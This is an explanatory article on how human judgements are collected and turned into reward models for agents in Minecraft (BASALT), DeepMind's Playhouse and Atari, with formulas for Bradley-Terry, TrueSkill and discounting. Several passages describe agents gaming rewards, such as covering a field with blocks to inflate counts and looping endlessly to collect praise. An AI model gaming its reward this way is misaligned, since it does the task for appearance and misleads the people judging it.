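In a village of oak and cobblestone, a plain box of 100 oak planks has s = 1 and passes once it has a door. A house with a pitched roof and a porch, made of 75 oak and cobblestone blocks and 25 of a darker wood, has s = 0.75 and fails. Yet most people would probably say the house suits the village better, and it is closer to the slight deviation BASALT's organisers wanted. Lowering the threshold to 70% would pass the house, but it would also pass a box that is 30% dirt.

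The damage rule has similar gaps. It fails a player who accidentally breaks one fence post and puts it back a block to the left, but passes one who leaves every block in place while walling up a neighbour's front door or attacking the villagers. A programmer could add a rule for each of these cases, but a rater who has read a few examples of harm can usually recognise others without a new rule.

Simple code can still reject some failures at this task before a rater has to watch them. *BEDD* uses right mouse clicks as a rough count of blocks placed, and people made around 180 when building a house. An agent that places no blocks has certainly not built one. However, *BEDD* warns against training an agent to maximise such counts, because it could easily exploit them by covering a field with blocks.

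## How are people's judgements collected?

After an agent attempts a task, someone has to watch the attempt and record a judgement. This can take from a few seconds to more than five minutes, depending on the format. The best format depends on how the judgements will be used. Training a reward model takes a huge number of them, so each one has to be quick, and occasional mistakes tend to average out. Ranking agents takes fewer, but every agent should get similar tasks and judges.

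### Comparing short clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then judged pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They could choose either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the system discarded the pair. An answer typically took three to five seconds. The contractors gave 700 answers for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, spending between 30 minutes and five hours on each. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing.

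Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score each one, as they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. This is probably because a rater scoring a robot's half-finished somersault has to remember what earned the same score an hour ago, while a rater comparing two somersaults only has to look at the two clips.

Clip length involved a trade-off. Raters needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, while the time they spent on longer clips grew roughly in proportion to length. Longer clips were more useful for training, but less useful per frame, so the team looked for the shortest length at which rating time had begun to grow in proportion to clip length. That length may have been too short for the Atari game Qbert, where clips could be confusing and the agent trained on people's choices never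 got past the first level.

To avoid asking people about pairs with predictable answers, the system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had three reward models predict the answer for each, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. People had to keep answering throughout training, because the agent's behaviour kept changing and led it into situations that earlier clips didn't show.

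Short clips suit a game with one goal. The two clips being compared usually started in different situations, which made people's answers harder to interpret, but the same description of the goal applied to both.

### Marking moments in one recording

In the Playhouse, the goal changes with every instruction. Suppose the agent puts two of three yellow fruits in a row in one five-minute episode, and in another it names the colour of a chest correctly but then knocks over a tower. Which episode is better depends on how hard the requests were and how much the tower matters, so two careful raters could easily disagree. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's team likens judging between such episodes to comparing an apple with an orange.

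Researchers who train language models can avoid the problem by having a model answer the same prompt twice. For the Playhouse, the team would have had to recreate the room and ask the setter to repeat the interaction. With a physical robot, restoring the room is itself hard. Even in a simulator, the two attempts can diverge because the setter reacts to what the agent does.

Two moments in the same episode are much easier to compare, since they share a room and usually an instruction. In one recording, the setter asks the agent to put a tissue roll in the bathtub. The situation just after the agent picks up the roll is clearly better than the one just before. The team therefore collected progress marks within single recordings. It treated a positive mark as a preference for the later situation over the earlier one, and a negative mark as the reverse.

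Raters saw each recording from the solver's viewpoint, with the chat beside it, and skimmed backwards and forwards by moving the mouse. Under the written rules, they gave a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or did something that brought it closer to doing so. They gave a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. DeepMind illustrated these rules with the instruction "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom":

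| Positive mark | Negative mark |
| --- | --- |
| The solver picks up the orange duck | The solver picks up something else |
| It moves into the bedroom | It wanders into a different room |
| It places the duck on the shelf | It puts the duck somewhere else |
| | It says random, irrelevant words |
| | It knocks over other objects |

Raters also marked everything the solver said. For example, if the setter asked whether there was a purple rocket in the room and there was one, raters marked "Yes" as positive and "No" as negative.

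These rules still require some judgement. If the duck is in the kitchen, the solver has to leave the bedroom to fetch it, but someone who took the examples very literally would mark that as a mistake.

The team collected 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 five-minute episodes, or about 14 per episode. Most episodes had one rater and the average was 1.2, so each rater made about 12 marks per episode. Playing every recording once at normal speed would take about 30,000 hours, which helps explain why the team let raters skim and why few episodes got a second rater. The same effort could go towards rating another episode, and for training a reward model, the extra variety is probably worth more than a second opinion.

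The recordings came from three kinds of session. In the first, which covers most of the examples so far, a person instructed an agent. In the second, two people played, which gave raters long stretches of good behaviour to mark. In the third, a second person watched from the agent's viewpoint, took over when it was clearly failing, finished the task and handed back control, so these recordings contain both a mistake and its correction.

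Judgements go out of date as the agent changes, because people have judged only the behaviour they have seen. In an experiment limited to building towers, the team recorded and judged 55,000 episodes with its first agent, then 66,000 more with the improved agent that resulted.

The format works best when a rater can recognise progress as it happens. The team warns that raters may focus on what is easy to judge in the moment, and its method gives every mark equal importance. Suppose the duck is at the bottom of a full toy box. Tipping the box out may be the quickest way to reach it, but a rater who sees toys scattered across the floor may mark this as a mistake. An agent trained on many such marks may learn to avoid a step it needs to take.

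### Live evaluation

Progress marks provided the training signal, but DeepMind's team measured success mainly through live evaluation, in which a person plays the setter for five minutes, makes up instructions, and says after each one whether the agent succeeded. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports an average of 3.5 instructions per session and about 2,200 sessions per agent. That comes to roughly 180 hours of human time and 7,700 judgements for each agent.

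In a live session the judge can answer the agent's questions or take an object the agent holds out. The judge also knows what the instruction was supposed to mean, whereas someone watching a recording has to guess. Live evaluation is therefore the best test of whether an agent is useful to the person instructing it.

The 7,700 verdicts aren't independent, because scores varied from one participant to another and for the same participant on different days. An agent's success rate is therefore less certain than the margin of about one percentage point either way that independent verdicts would give. People also gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, which makes a weak agent look better than it is. Running more sessions doesn't correct this bias.

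The agent also has to respond at the speed of the game, about 30 steps per second. The best agent in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* was too large to run that fast, so the team couldn't evaluate it live.

### The Standardised Test Suite

The same team designed the Standardised Test Suite to give every agent identical requests. Each test starts from a recording of two people playing, which the team has kept out of training. The simulator recreates the room and replays the episode up to a chosen point, often just after the setter has given an instruction. During the replay, the agent receives what the human solver saw and has to take the same actions. It then acts freely for a fixed time. Raters later watch a video of the result and mark only the first moment of success or failure. The agent's score is the percentage of its attempts that succeed.

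In one scenario the instruction was "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". In one attempt, the agent picked up the pillow and touched the correct candle with it, closely following what the human had done. In another, the agent picked up the yellow candle and touched a nearby cushion with it. The agent had evidently understood part of the request, but the rater had to mark the attempt as a failure because the format has no partial credit.

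The first suite had 160 scenarios, ten in each of 16 categories such as lifting objects and answering yes-or-no questions. The team selected them from a month of recordings, including both easy and hard cases in each category. Because agents choose their actions partly at random, each agent attempted every scenario ten times, giving raters 1,600 videos to judge per agent.

This took less than a sixth of the human hours that live evaluation did. Most of the saving seems to come from collecting 1,600 verdicts instead of 7,700. The team attributes it to skimming a video being quicker than thinking of an instruction and playing through it, but a sixth of live evaluation's 180 hours is about 30 hours, or nearly 70 seconds per video, compared with about 86 seconds per instruction in a live session. Fewer verdicts are enough partly because every agent faces the same scenarios, so no agent can score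 higher just because its setters gave it easier instructions. With 25% fewer raters than before, the team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month.

If scores are roughly normally distributed, the suite's correlation of 0.81 with live evaluation means that it ranks about 81% of pairs of agents in the same order as live evaluation does, compared with 73% for scripted tests. With so few agents, though, the 95% interval for that correlation is very roughly 0.55 to 0.93.

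A fixed set of scenarios also becomes less informative as agents improve. The team chose difficult requests for its later set of 162 scenarios, partly by looking for moments when a second person had taken over from the agent.

The suite requires researchers to restore the world to its exact state at the chosen point in the recording. Even in the simulator this took a lot of engineering, and the team thinks it is probably impractical outside simulation. The setter also stands still and says nothing once the agent takes over, so the agent gets no answer if it asks which candle to touch, and it can't hand the setter anything. Researchers could split a conversation into a separate scenario for each turn, but then each turn would follow from what a human solver had said earlier, not from the agent's own words. The suite is therefore best for comparing many versions of an agent on single requests,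 and researchers still have to test conversation live.

### BASALT's matches

In each match of the 2021 BASALT contest, as Shah and colleagues describe it, a contractor watched videos of two agents attempting the same Minecraft task and decided which had done it better. The organisers could compare whole attempts because both agents had the same task and the same starting point. Minecraft generates each world from a number called a seed, so using the same seed gives two agents identical surroundings.

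The organisers preferred matches to individual scores because, as *BEDD* argues, it is hard to score a half-finished attempt with nothing to compare it to. Two such attempts can still differ clearly. For example, one judge preferred a player that hadn't finished the waterfall task because the other "couldn't even manage to climb the side of a mountain".

In 2021 the judges were a small group of hired contractors. In 2022 the organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Workers needed more than 10,000 accepted jobs and an acceptance rate of at least 99%, and they had to pass a short Minecraft quiz with questions such as what a bed is for.

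These workers saw the two videos side by side, with the task description above them. For the waterfall task, they first ticked whether each player had made a waterfall and had ended the video looking at it. They then compared the players on location, picture, how efficiently they moved and how human they seemed. Finally, they chose the better player overall or declared a draw, and gave a reason at least 100 characters long.

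The organisers used the written reasons to detect careless work. According to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, they removed 417 answers, about 12% of the total, for problems such as duplicated or irrelevant text. They found that the reasons helped substantially with this and recommended that other contests ask for them too.

### From matches to a ranking

The organisers ranked the agents from their match results using TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft researchers developed for online games. It keeps an estimate of each agent's skill, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. All agents start with the same estimate and a large uncertainty. Winning a match raises an agent's estimate and losing lowers it. The change is larger when the result is surprising or when little is known about the agent.

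Leaving draws aside, the probability that agent A beats agent B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+2\beta^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the agents into a probability, and β measures how much an agent's performance varies from match to match. With the system's usual starting values (μ = 25, σ = 8.3 and β = 4.2), each of two new agents has a 50% chance. If A wins, its estimate rises to about 29.2, B's falls to about 20.8, and both uncertainties shrink to about 7.2. A's chance of winning a rematch is now about 76%, so a second win would move the estimates by only about 1.8 points, compared with 4.2 the first time.

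The uncertainties also help organisers decide which match to show next. In 2022 they chose the pairs of videos that would reduce the remaining uncertainty most. The older Elo system from chess, which BEDD considers as an alternative, doesn't measure uncertainty.

The organisers computed separate skill estimates for each task. To combine them, they took each agent's distance from the average estimate on that task and divided it by the spread among the agents. If the spread was less than 1, they divided by 1 instead, so that tiny differences on a task where all the agents behaved almost identically couldn't decide the contest.

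Even after thousands of comparisons in 2021, the typical uncertainty for an agent on one task was about 0.7. If the errors are independent, two agents would have to be almost two points apart before we could be reasonably sure which was better. Shah and colleagues thought a second round of judging could plausibly have reordered the top three teams.

TrueSkill scores also depend on which agents are in the pool, so a score from 2021 can't be compared directly with one from 2022. The 2022 organisers included two expert human players and an agent that acted at random as reference points, so readers can see how far the best entry is from human play.

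### What the matches cost

BEDD contains the 3,049 comparisons that remained from the 2022 contest. Collecting them took 65 workers 273 hours, or over five minutes per comparison. The organisers had expected each comparison to take 15 minutes and paid $3.75 for it, so workers earned about $44 an hour instead of the planned $15. The total cost was $14,849, or almost $5 per usable comparison, while the Atari comparisons cost less than one cent each at the minimum wage. But for each BASALT comparison, a judge watched two whole attempts and answered about nine questions.

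The 17 agents make 136 possible pairs, or 544 across the four tasks, so each pair gets an average of only five to six comparisons per task. TrueSkill makes up for this by combining results across opponents. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will rank above C even if A and C have rarely been compared.

Judging was slow as well as expensive. In 2021 the organisers announced the winners only about a week before the workshop where they presented the contest, and they recommended allowing three months in future. That year's public leaderboard had too few judgements to be reliable, and the final ranking was completely different. Entrants therefore couldn't easily tell whether a change had improved their agent.

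BEDD lets researchers reuse some of this work. They can run a new agent from the same starting points and pay people to compare its videos with the stored ones, without repeating all the comparisons among the older agents. BEDD's guidelines still require human judges for the final evaluation.

### More raters or more grades

For *SIMA 2*, five people independently judged each video as a success or failure. The Playhouse recordings had an average of only 1.2 raters each. The difference makes sense because the *SIMA 2* ratings measured success, and an error in them directly affects an agent's reported score. If each rater were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five would be right about 94% of the time. The improvement would be smaller if several raters misunderstood the instruction in the same way.

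The SIMA Team also had people compare two attempts at the same instruction and say which was more successful. The team used both kinds of judgement for calibration and evaluation.

Raters can also give more information if they are offered more than two grades. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, had people watch one behaviour at a time and grade it as, for example, "bad", "neutral" or "good". They point out that someone comparing two poor attempts can only call them equally good, which is also the answer they would give for two excellent attempts. BASALT's tick-box questions partly solved this by recording what each player had achieved, but a grade directly records how good each attempt was.

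Participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study graded simulated robots on two tasks and reported a low mental workload, although results varied a lot between people. Kharyal and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people found grading less effort than comparing. These results need not contradict Christiano and colleagues' finding that comparisons are easier to make consistently. Choosing among three broad grades requires much less precision than giving a numerical score, and a format can be less tiring without being more consistent.

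Ratings can become inconsistent because a rater's standards change as the agent improves. A robot that staggers forward two steps may look good on the first day and bad a week later. Kharyal and colleagues therefore let the set of grades change during training. At first there are several grades for poor behaviour, because the agent produces little else. Once better attempts appear, these grades merge into a single low grade, and new grades can be added for behaviour outside the existing range.

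Kharyal and colleagues also describe two formats from earlier research that let raters make even finer distinctions. With *scaled preferences*, a rater compares two behaviours and says how strongly they prefer one. With *reward sketching*, a rater watches one behaviour and continuously indicates how close it is to the goal. This resembles the Playhouse marks, except that the rater gives a value for every moment instead of choosing which moments to mark.

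The experiments with grades used robot tasks with a fixed goal. Grading in the Playhouse would bring back the problem of comparing different requests, because a rater would have to decide whether a "good" attempt at lifting a duck was as good as a "good" attempt at building a tower.

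## How does a judgement become a reward?

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every step the agent takes, but a rater only chooses between two clips or marks a few moments in a recording. Researchers therefore assume that each judgement reflects a hidden quantity called *utility*, which is how good the rater thinks the behaviour or situation is. They train a reward model to estimate utility, then calculate rewards from its estimates.

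### From choices to utilities

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each option a positive weight w, and suppose that the chance of someone choosing A over B is A's share of the two weights:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B}.$$

If A has weight 3 and B has weight 1, people choose A 75% of the time. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so it is convenient to write each weight as e<sup>U</sup>, where U is the utility. Dividing the top and bottom by e<sup>U(A)</sup> then gives

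$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{U(A)}}{e^{U(A)}+e^{U(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(A)-U(B))}} = \sigma\big(U(A)-U(B)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the utilities are equal, the chance is 50%. It is 73% if A is ahead by 1, and 95% if A is ahead by 3. Adding 100 to both utilities changes nothing.

The model also makes the strong assumption that the odds of people's preferences multiply. If people prefer A to B at odds of three to one, and B to C at two to one, they must prefer A to C at six to one. Real choices needn't follow this rule exactly, but assuming it lets a network place thousands of separate judgements on a single scale.

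Researchers fit the network by minimising −ln P, where P is the probability it gives to the choice a rater made. The loss is 0.11 when P is 90% and 2.30 when P is 10%. BASALT's organisers used a curve of almost the same shape to turn matches into rankings, but their system only estimates the skill of agents that judges have seen. A reward model takes behaviour as input, so it can also score an attempt that no one has watched.

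### Comparing clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, A and B are short clips. The network predicts a reward r̂ for every observation o in a clip, and the clip's utility is the sum:

$$U(A)=\sum_{o\in A}\hat r(o), \qquad \text{loss} = -\sum_{(A,B)}\Big[\mu_A \ln P(A\succ B)+\mu_B \ln P(B\succ A)\Big].$$

If the rater chose A, μ<sub>A</sub> is 1 and μ<sub>B</sub> is 0. If the rater called the clips equally good, both values are 0.5, and the loss is lowest when the two sums are equal. A follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), uses the same loss.

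An Atari clip contains 25 steps, and the rater's choice doesn't show which of them mattered. The network can only learn this from many clips, and it tends to credit whatever usually comes before success. This can help the agent. In the racing game Enduro, an agent acting at random rarely passes another car, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. Raters tended to favour clips that showed any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their choices did better than one trained on the score with a similar algorithm.

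Raters sometimes click on the wrong clip, even when one is obviously better. The plain formula gives this almost no probability. If A is ahead by 10 and the rater picks B, the loss is about 10, so a single mistake can change the network a lot. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05 and reduces the loss from the same mistake to about 3.

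Comparisons between clips don't determine the reward's zero point. Adding 1 to the reward at every step adds 25 to the total for each 25-step clip, so the model's predictions of which clip a person will prefer stay the same. But in a game that ends when the player dies, a constant bonus for each step encourages the agent to stay alive, while a constant penalty encourages it to die quickly. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards so that they averaged zero. They also hid the ends of games from their agents, mainly so that these wouldn't reveal the goal, which also removes this problem. The learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of the rewards too, and Ibarz and colleagues rescaled theirs every 100,000 steps.

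A loss for grades works differently. In each training step, Kharyal and colleagues take one attempt from each grade, add up its predicted rewards and rank the totals. The loss is the average squared difference between rank and grade:

$$\mathcal L = \frac1n\sum_{i}\big(\text{rank}_i-\text{grade}_i\big)^2.$$

Suppose three attempts have the grades 1, 2 and 0, where 2 is best, but the network ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the average difference, (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. In practice, training uses a smoothed ranking, because ordinary ranks change in jumps and give the network no gradient to follow. The paper proves that the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that rank every attempt in order of its grade. The proof assumes that raters never give a wrong grade, which is unlikely to hold for real raters.

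### Comparing two moments of one episode

Playhouse raters marked progress within a single recording, so the two things to compare are an earlier and a later moment. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls its method the *inter-temporal Bradley-Terry* model. The reward model takes in all the images and dialogue up to time t and outputs one number, the utility u<sub>t</sub>. Training then takes pairs of moments, t<sub>1</sub> and a later t<sub>2</sub>, and applies a loss that depends on the marks between them:

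$$
\ell(t_1,t_2)=
\begin{cases}
-\ln\sigma(u_{t_2}-u_{t_1}) & \text{only positive marks}\\
-\ln\sigma(u_{t_1}-u_{t_2}) & \text{only negative marks}\\
C\,(u_{t_2}-u_{t_1})^2 & \text{no marks}\\
0 & \text{marks of both kinds}
\end{cases}
$$

The first line trains the network to assign higher utility after a positive mark than before it, and the second trains it to assign lower utility after a negative mark. These signs follow the appendix's pseudocode. The formula in the main text swaps the two utilities, so maximising it as a log-likelihood would train the network to assign higher utility to mistakes.

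The third line, weighted by a constant C, penalises changes in estimated utility where raters marked nothing. For example, utility should hardly change while the agent carries a duck across the room. Without this penalty, the estimates could drift between marks, and the agent would receive rewards for the drift. However, if a rater overlooks real progress, the penalty trains the network to treat it as no progress.

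Suppose that the instruction is to lift the orange duck, and that the agent lifts it and then drops it. With invented utilities, the calculation goes like this:

| Moment | Utility | Mark since the previous moment | Loss for this pair | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before lifting the duck | 0.2 | | | |
| After lifting it | 1.0 | Positive | −ln σ(0.8) = 0.371 | +0.8 |
| After dropping it | 0.4 | Negative | −ln σ(0.6) = 0.437 | −0.6 |

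The network's utility changes in the right direction in both cases, so both losses are below 0.693, the loss when the two utilities are equal. If utility had fallen by 0.8 when the agent lifted the duck, the first loss would have been 1.171.

Marks of both kinds fall between the first and last moments in the table, so that pair has no loss. The raters' marks therefore don't show whether an agent that has dropped the duck is better off than one that never picked it up. The network's ranking of the two, 0.4 against 0.2, would have to come from other recordings.

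The size of a reward depends largely on how consistently raters mark similar moments, because a mark doesn't record how much things have improved. If raters give a positive mark to a fraction p of similar moments and a negative mark to the rest, the loss is lowest when σ(Δu) = p, where Δu is the change in utility. A change of 0.8 corresponds to 69% positive marks, and a change of 2.2 to 90%. (This leaves out the penalty for unmarked stretches, which makes the changes smaller.) Picking up the right object could therefore get a larger reward than a difficult final placement simply because it is easier to recognise.

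### From utility to reward

The reward for each step is the change in estimated utility:

$$r_t = u_{t+1}-u_t.$$

If we add up the rewards over an episode of T steps, all the intermediate utilities cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t=(u_1-u_0)+(u_2-u_1)+\dots+(u_T-u_{T-1})=u_T-u_0.$$

In the example, +0.8 and −0.6 add up to 0.2, which is the final utility minus the initial one. An agent that maximised this sum would gain nothing by lifting the duck and putting it back.

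But the Playhouse agent maximised a *discounted* sum, in which a reward k steps ahead counts for γ<sup>k</sup> of its full value. The team set γ to 0.96. Suppose that the agent gains 0.8 by lifting the duck and loses all of it ten steps later. The discounted total is

$$0.8-0.96^{10}\times 0.8 = 0.8\times(1-0.665)\approx +0.27.$$

The agent makes a net gain even though the situation is no better than before, because the loss arrives later than the gain. This is a calculation from the published settings, and the team did not report it as a failure. The agent would still earn more by lifting the duck once and holding on to it, which earns 0.8, than by lifting and dropping it forever in a 20-step cycle, which would earn a total approaching 0.48.

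Rearranging the discounted sum shows what the agent is really maximising. For a long episode,

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t(u_{t+1}-u_t)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}u_t-u_0.$$

The weights (1 − γ)γ<sup>t−1</sup> add up to 1, so the first term on the right is a weighted average of future utility, with the most weight on the near future. The team said it aimed to optimise the change in utility from the start of the episode to the end, but with the discount, the agent tries to reach high utility soon and stay there.

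The discount makes the agent favour rewards that come soon. Suppose that tipping out a toy box lowers utility by 0.6 but lets the agent reach the duck 20 steps later, which raises utility by 1.0. Without a discount, the plan is worth +0.4. With a discount factor of γ = 0.96, it is worth −0.6 + 0.44, or −0.16, so the agent would do better to leave the box alone. The weight on future rewards halves about every 17 steps. That is just over half a second if a step is one frame of the game, or about four and a half seconds if it is one of the agent's decisions, each of which covers eight movement actions. Either way, the agent depends on raters having marked the intermediate stages of a long task.

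### The comparison with reward shaping

*Reward shaping* means adding extra rewards to a task's real reward to guide the agent towards it. Shaping can go wrong if the agent finds a way to keep collecting the extra rewards without doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a safe form. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and gives an extra reward for moving from s to s′ of

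$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Because the formula includes γ, the discounted extra rewards cancel, and the best policy for the task stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, no other kind of extra reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, apart from simple rescaling. Wiewiora (2011) reports in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common learning algorithms, this shaping has the same effect as starting the agent's value estimates at Φ, so the potential is a first guess that the task's real reward can later correct.

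The Playhouse reward looks like shaping with the γ left out, and we can split it accordingly:

$$u_{t+1}-u_t=\underbrace{(\gamma u_{t+1}-u_t)}_{\text{safe shaping}}+\underbrace{(1-\gamma)\,u_{t+1}}_{\text{what remains}}.$$

By Ng and colleagues' theorem, the first part doesn't affect which policy is best. That depends entirely on the second part, which is 4% of the current utility at every step. DeepMind's team couldn't have fixed the discounting problem by putting γ back in, because only the first part would have remained. Over a long episode, every policy would then have had the same discounted total, −u<sub>0</sub>, and the agent would have had nothing to learn. In ordinary shaping the task supplies its own reward, but in the Playhouse the raters' judgements are the only source, so nothing corrects the utility estimates if they are wrong.

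The argument that an agent gains no reward by going in loops also requires utility to return to its old value when the world returns to its earlier state. The Playhouse reward model has a memory of the whole episode, so it could assign a higher utility to the agent's second lift of the duck than to the first. This might happen if raters often marked the lift and overlooked the drop. Researchers working with live feedback had already run into a similar problem.

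### What does a trainer's +1 mean?

A trainer watches an agent and presses a key for +1 or −1. The simplest approach is to treat that number as a reward and have the agent maximise the sum of future rewards. Knox and Stone explain why this can go badly in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the trainers were training Tetris agents that couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

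If most feedback is positive, some loop of behaviour will probably earn more praise than criticism each time round. An agent walking in circles might get +1 whenever it heads towards the goal, and nothing on the way back. Without discounting, the loop's total reward is infinite. Reaching the goal ends the episode and the praise, so the agent earns more by never reaching it. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem. A discount factor slightly below 1 doesn't necessarily help. At 0.99, a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is still worth about 50.

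Researchers tested different discount factors by training agents on 19 reward models, each built from one person's feedback in a task where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Without discounting, all 19 agents had the worst possible performance, and with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of them did. The researchers watched five of the undiscounted agents, and each was going round in a loop. These agents also collected more predicted human reward than agents that reached the top.

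The people in that experiment had been training agents that looked only at immediate reward, and might have given different feedback to more far-sighted ones. So in a second experiment, 42 participants trained an agent in a small maze with the discount factor already set. Results again got worse as the factor rose from 0 to 1. Some trainers tried to adapt, and one whose agent had a factor of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward.

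In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found that the problem eased when the task continued after the agent reached the goal, because reaching it no longer ended the reward. The Playhouse works this way, since an episode lasts five minutes however many instructions the agent completes. But Knox and Stone's fix was less reliable when the agent updated its estimates mainly for nearby states.

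Knox and Stone's TAMER avoids loops by treating feedback as a *value*, which already allows for an action's consequences. First, it works out which action the feedback refers to. In Tetris, the experiment by Li and colleagues simply assigned it to the latest move. A robot that acts every 33 milliseconds is harder, because people take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react and a key press could refer to any of about 18 decisions. TAMER spreads the credit among them. It then trains a model Ĥ(s, a) to predict the feedback for action a in state s, and chooses

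$$a=\arg\max_{a}\hat H(s,a).$$

TAMER is reinforcement learning with γ = 0, so repeating a loop of actions can't build up a large total reward. The drawback is that the trainer has to teach the behaviour itself. An agent that looks ahead could learn from a reward for reaching the goal and find a new route if the usual one was blocked, but a TAMER agent would need new feedback.

MacGlashan and colleagues found another weakness in TAMER. They used many quick rewards to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this once, it drove forward. TAMER had treated the single reward as new evidence of the value of staying still. Because that reward was smaller than the earlier burst of rewards, the estimate for staying still dropped below the one for driving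 forward, so the reward in effect worked as a punishment.

In COACH, their own algorithm, feedback stands for an action's *advantage* over the agent's current behaviour:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s).$$

Here V<sup>π</sup>(s) is the future reward expected from state s under the current policy π, and Q<sup>π</sup>(s, a) is the future reward expected if the agent first takes action a. As the agent comes to choose a good action every time, its advantage falls to zero. This fits the way trainers give less praise as an agent improves. COACH uses the feedback f to adjust the policy's parameters θ directly:

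$$\Delta\theta=\alpha f\,\nabla_\theta \ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where α sets the size of the adjustment. Any positive f makes the action more likely, and silence changes nothing. To allow for reaction time, the robot version applied feedback to what the robot had done about 0.2 seconds earlier. It also kept a fading record of previous actions, so that a strong reward of +4 could reinforce a long sequence.

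COACH learned all five of the robot's behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts, such as driving back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The comparison favours COACH somewhat, because the trainer was one of its designers and used the teaching strategies it was built to support.

Playhouse progress marks are closest to the advantage reading. If utility measures how promising the situation is, the change in utility measures how much the last step helped. However, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the change as a reward and adds up future changes, which an agent following the advantage reading wouldn't need to do. Its discount factor of 0.96 places it between TAMER, which ignores future rewards, and the undiscounted sum that led to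 loops.

### Training the reward model

The Playhouse reward model has the same architecture as the agent, plus a small extra network that outputs the utility. DeepMind's team started it from the parameters of an agent already trained by behavioural cloning. This makes sense because judging behaviour also requires recognising a duck and understanding "next to". The team then trained the reward model on the inter-temporal loss while continuing two of the agent's objectives, copying human actions and matching images to words. All three had equal weight.

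The team also made artificial failures. For each training episode, with a probability of 0.33, it either swapped the setter's instruction for one from another episode or replaced something the solver had said with words from elsewhere. A recording of an agent lifting a duck might be paired with the instruction "Go to the bathroom", and the model learns to treat the behaviour as wrong. Without such examples, a model could get most marks right by ignoring the instruction and learning that picking things up is usually good. The swap must occasionally produce a match by accident, for example if the new instruction is "Lift a toy".

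Ibarz and colleagues created extra training data in a similar way in some of their Atari experiments. They paired clips of the early agent with clips of expert play and automatically labelled the expert clip as better. This also takes no rater time, but it assumes that every expert clip is better, whereas the Playhouse team only had to assume that a random instruction wouldn't fit.

In the examples that DeepMind's team shows, the finished model's rewards follow the raters' marks. When the instruction was to make a row of yellow fruit, the model gave a positive reward for picking up a yellow fruit and a negative reward for picking up a red one. When the team replaced the agent's correct answers to a question with wrong ones, the model gave negative rewards, but they were less negative for plausible answers than for nonsense. The model learned this distinction without labels for it, since raters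 had only marked answers as right or wrong.

The team also tried a more direct alternative, an *autoregressive* model that predicts the marks themselves. At each step it estimates the probability of a positive mark, a negative mark or no mark, given its earlier outputs. It then samples one of the three from those probabilities and gives the agent a reward of +1, −1 or 0. An agent trained this way did better than one trained only by cloning, but significantly worse than one trained with the inter-temporal model.

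The timing of raters' clicks may be part of the reason. If a rater clicks half a second late, the autoregressive model learns to predict the mark at the wrong step. The inter-temporal model compares many pairs of moments on either side of the mark, and most of those pairs are still in the right order. The autoregressive model also adds noise by drawing the reward at random. And because it rewards marks directly, a predicted +1 for lifting the duck stays in the total unless the model also predicts a −1 for dropping it. This makes it closer to the interpretation of feedback that produced positive circuits.

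### Training the agent

The agent also starts from behavioural cloning, because judgements of an agent that almost always fails carry little information. Ibarz and colleagues give the related reason that random exploration covers too few situations for raters to have anything informative to compare. They also estimate that preferences provide only a few hundred bits of information per person per hour, so it is wasteful to use them to teach basics that a demonstration can show.

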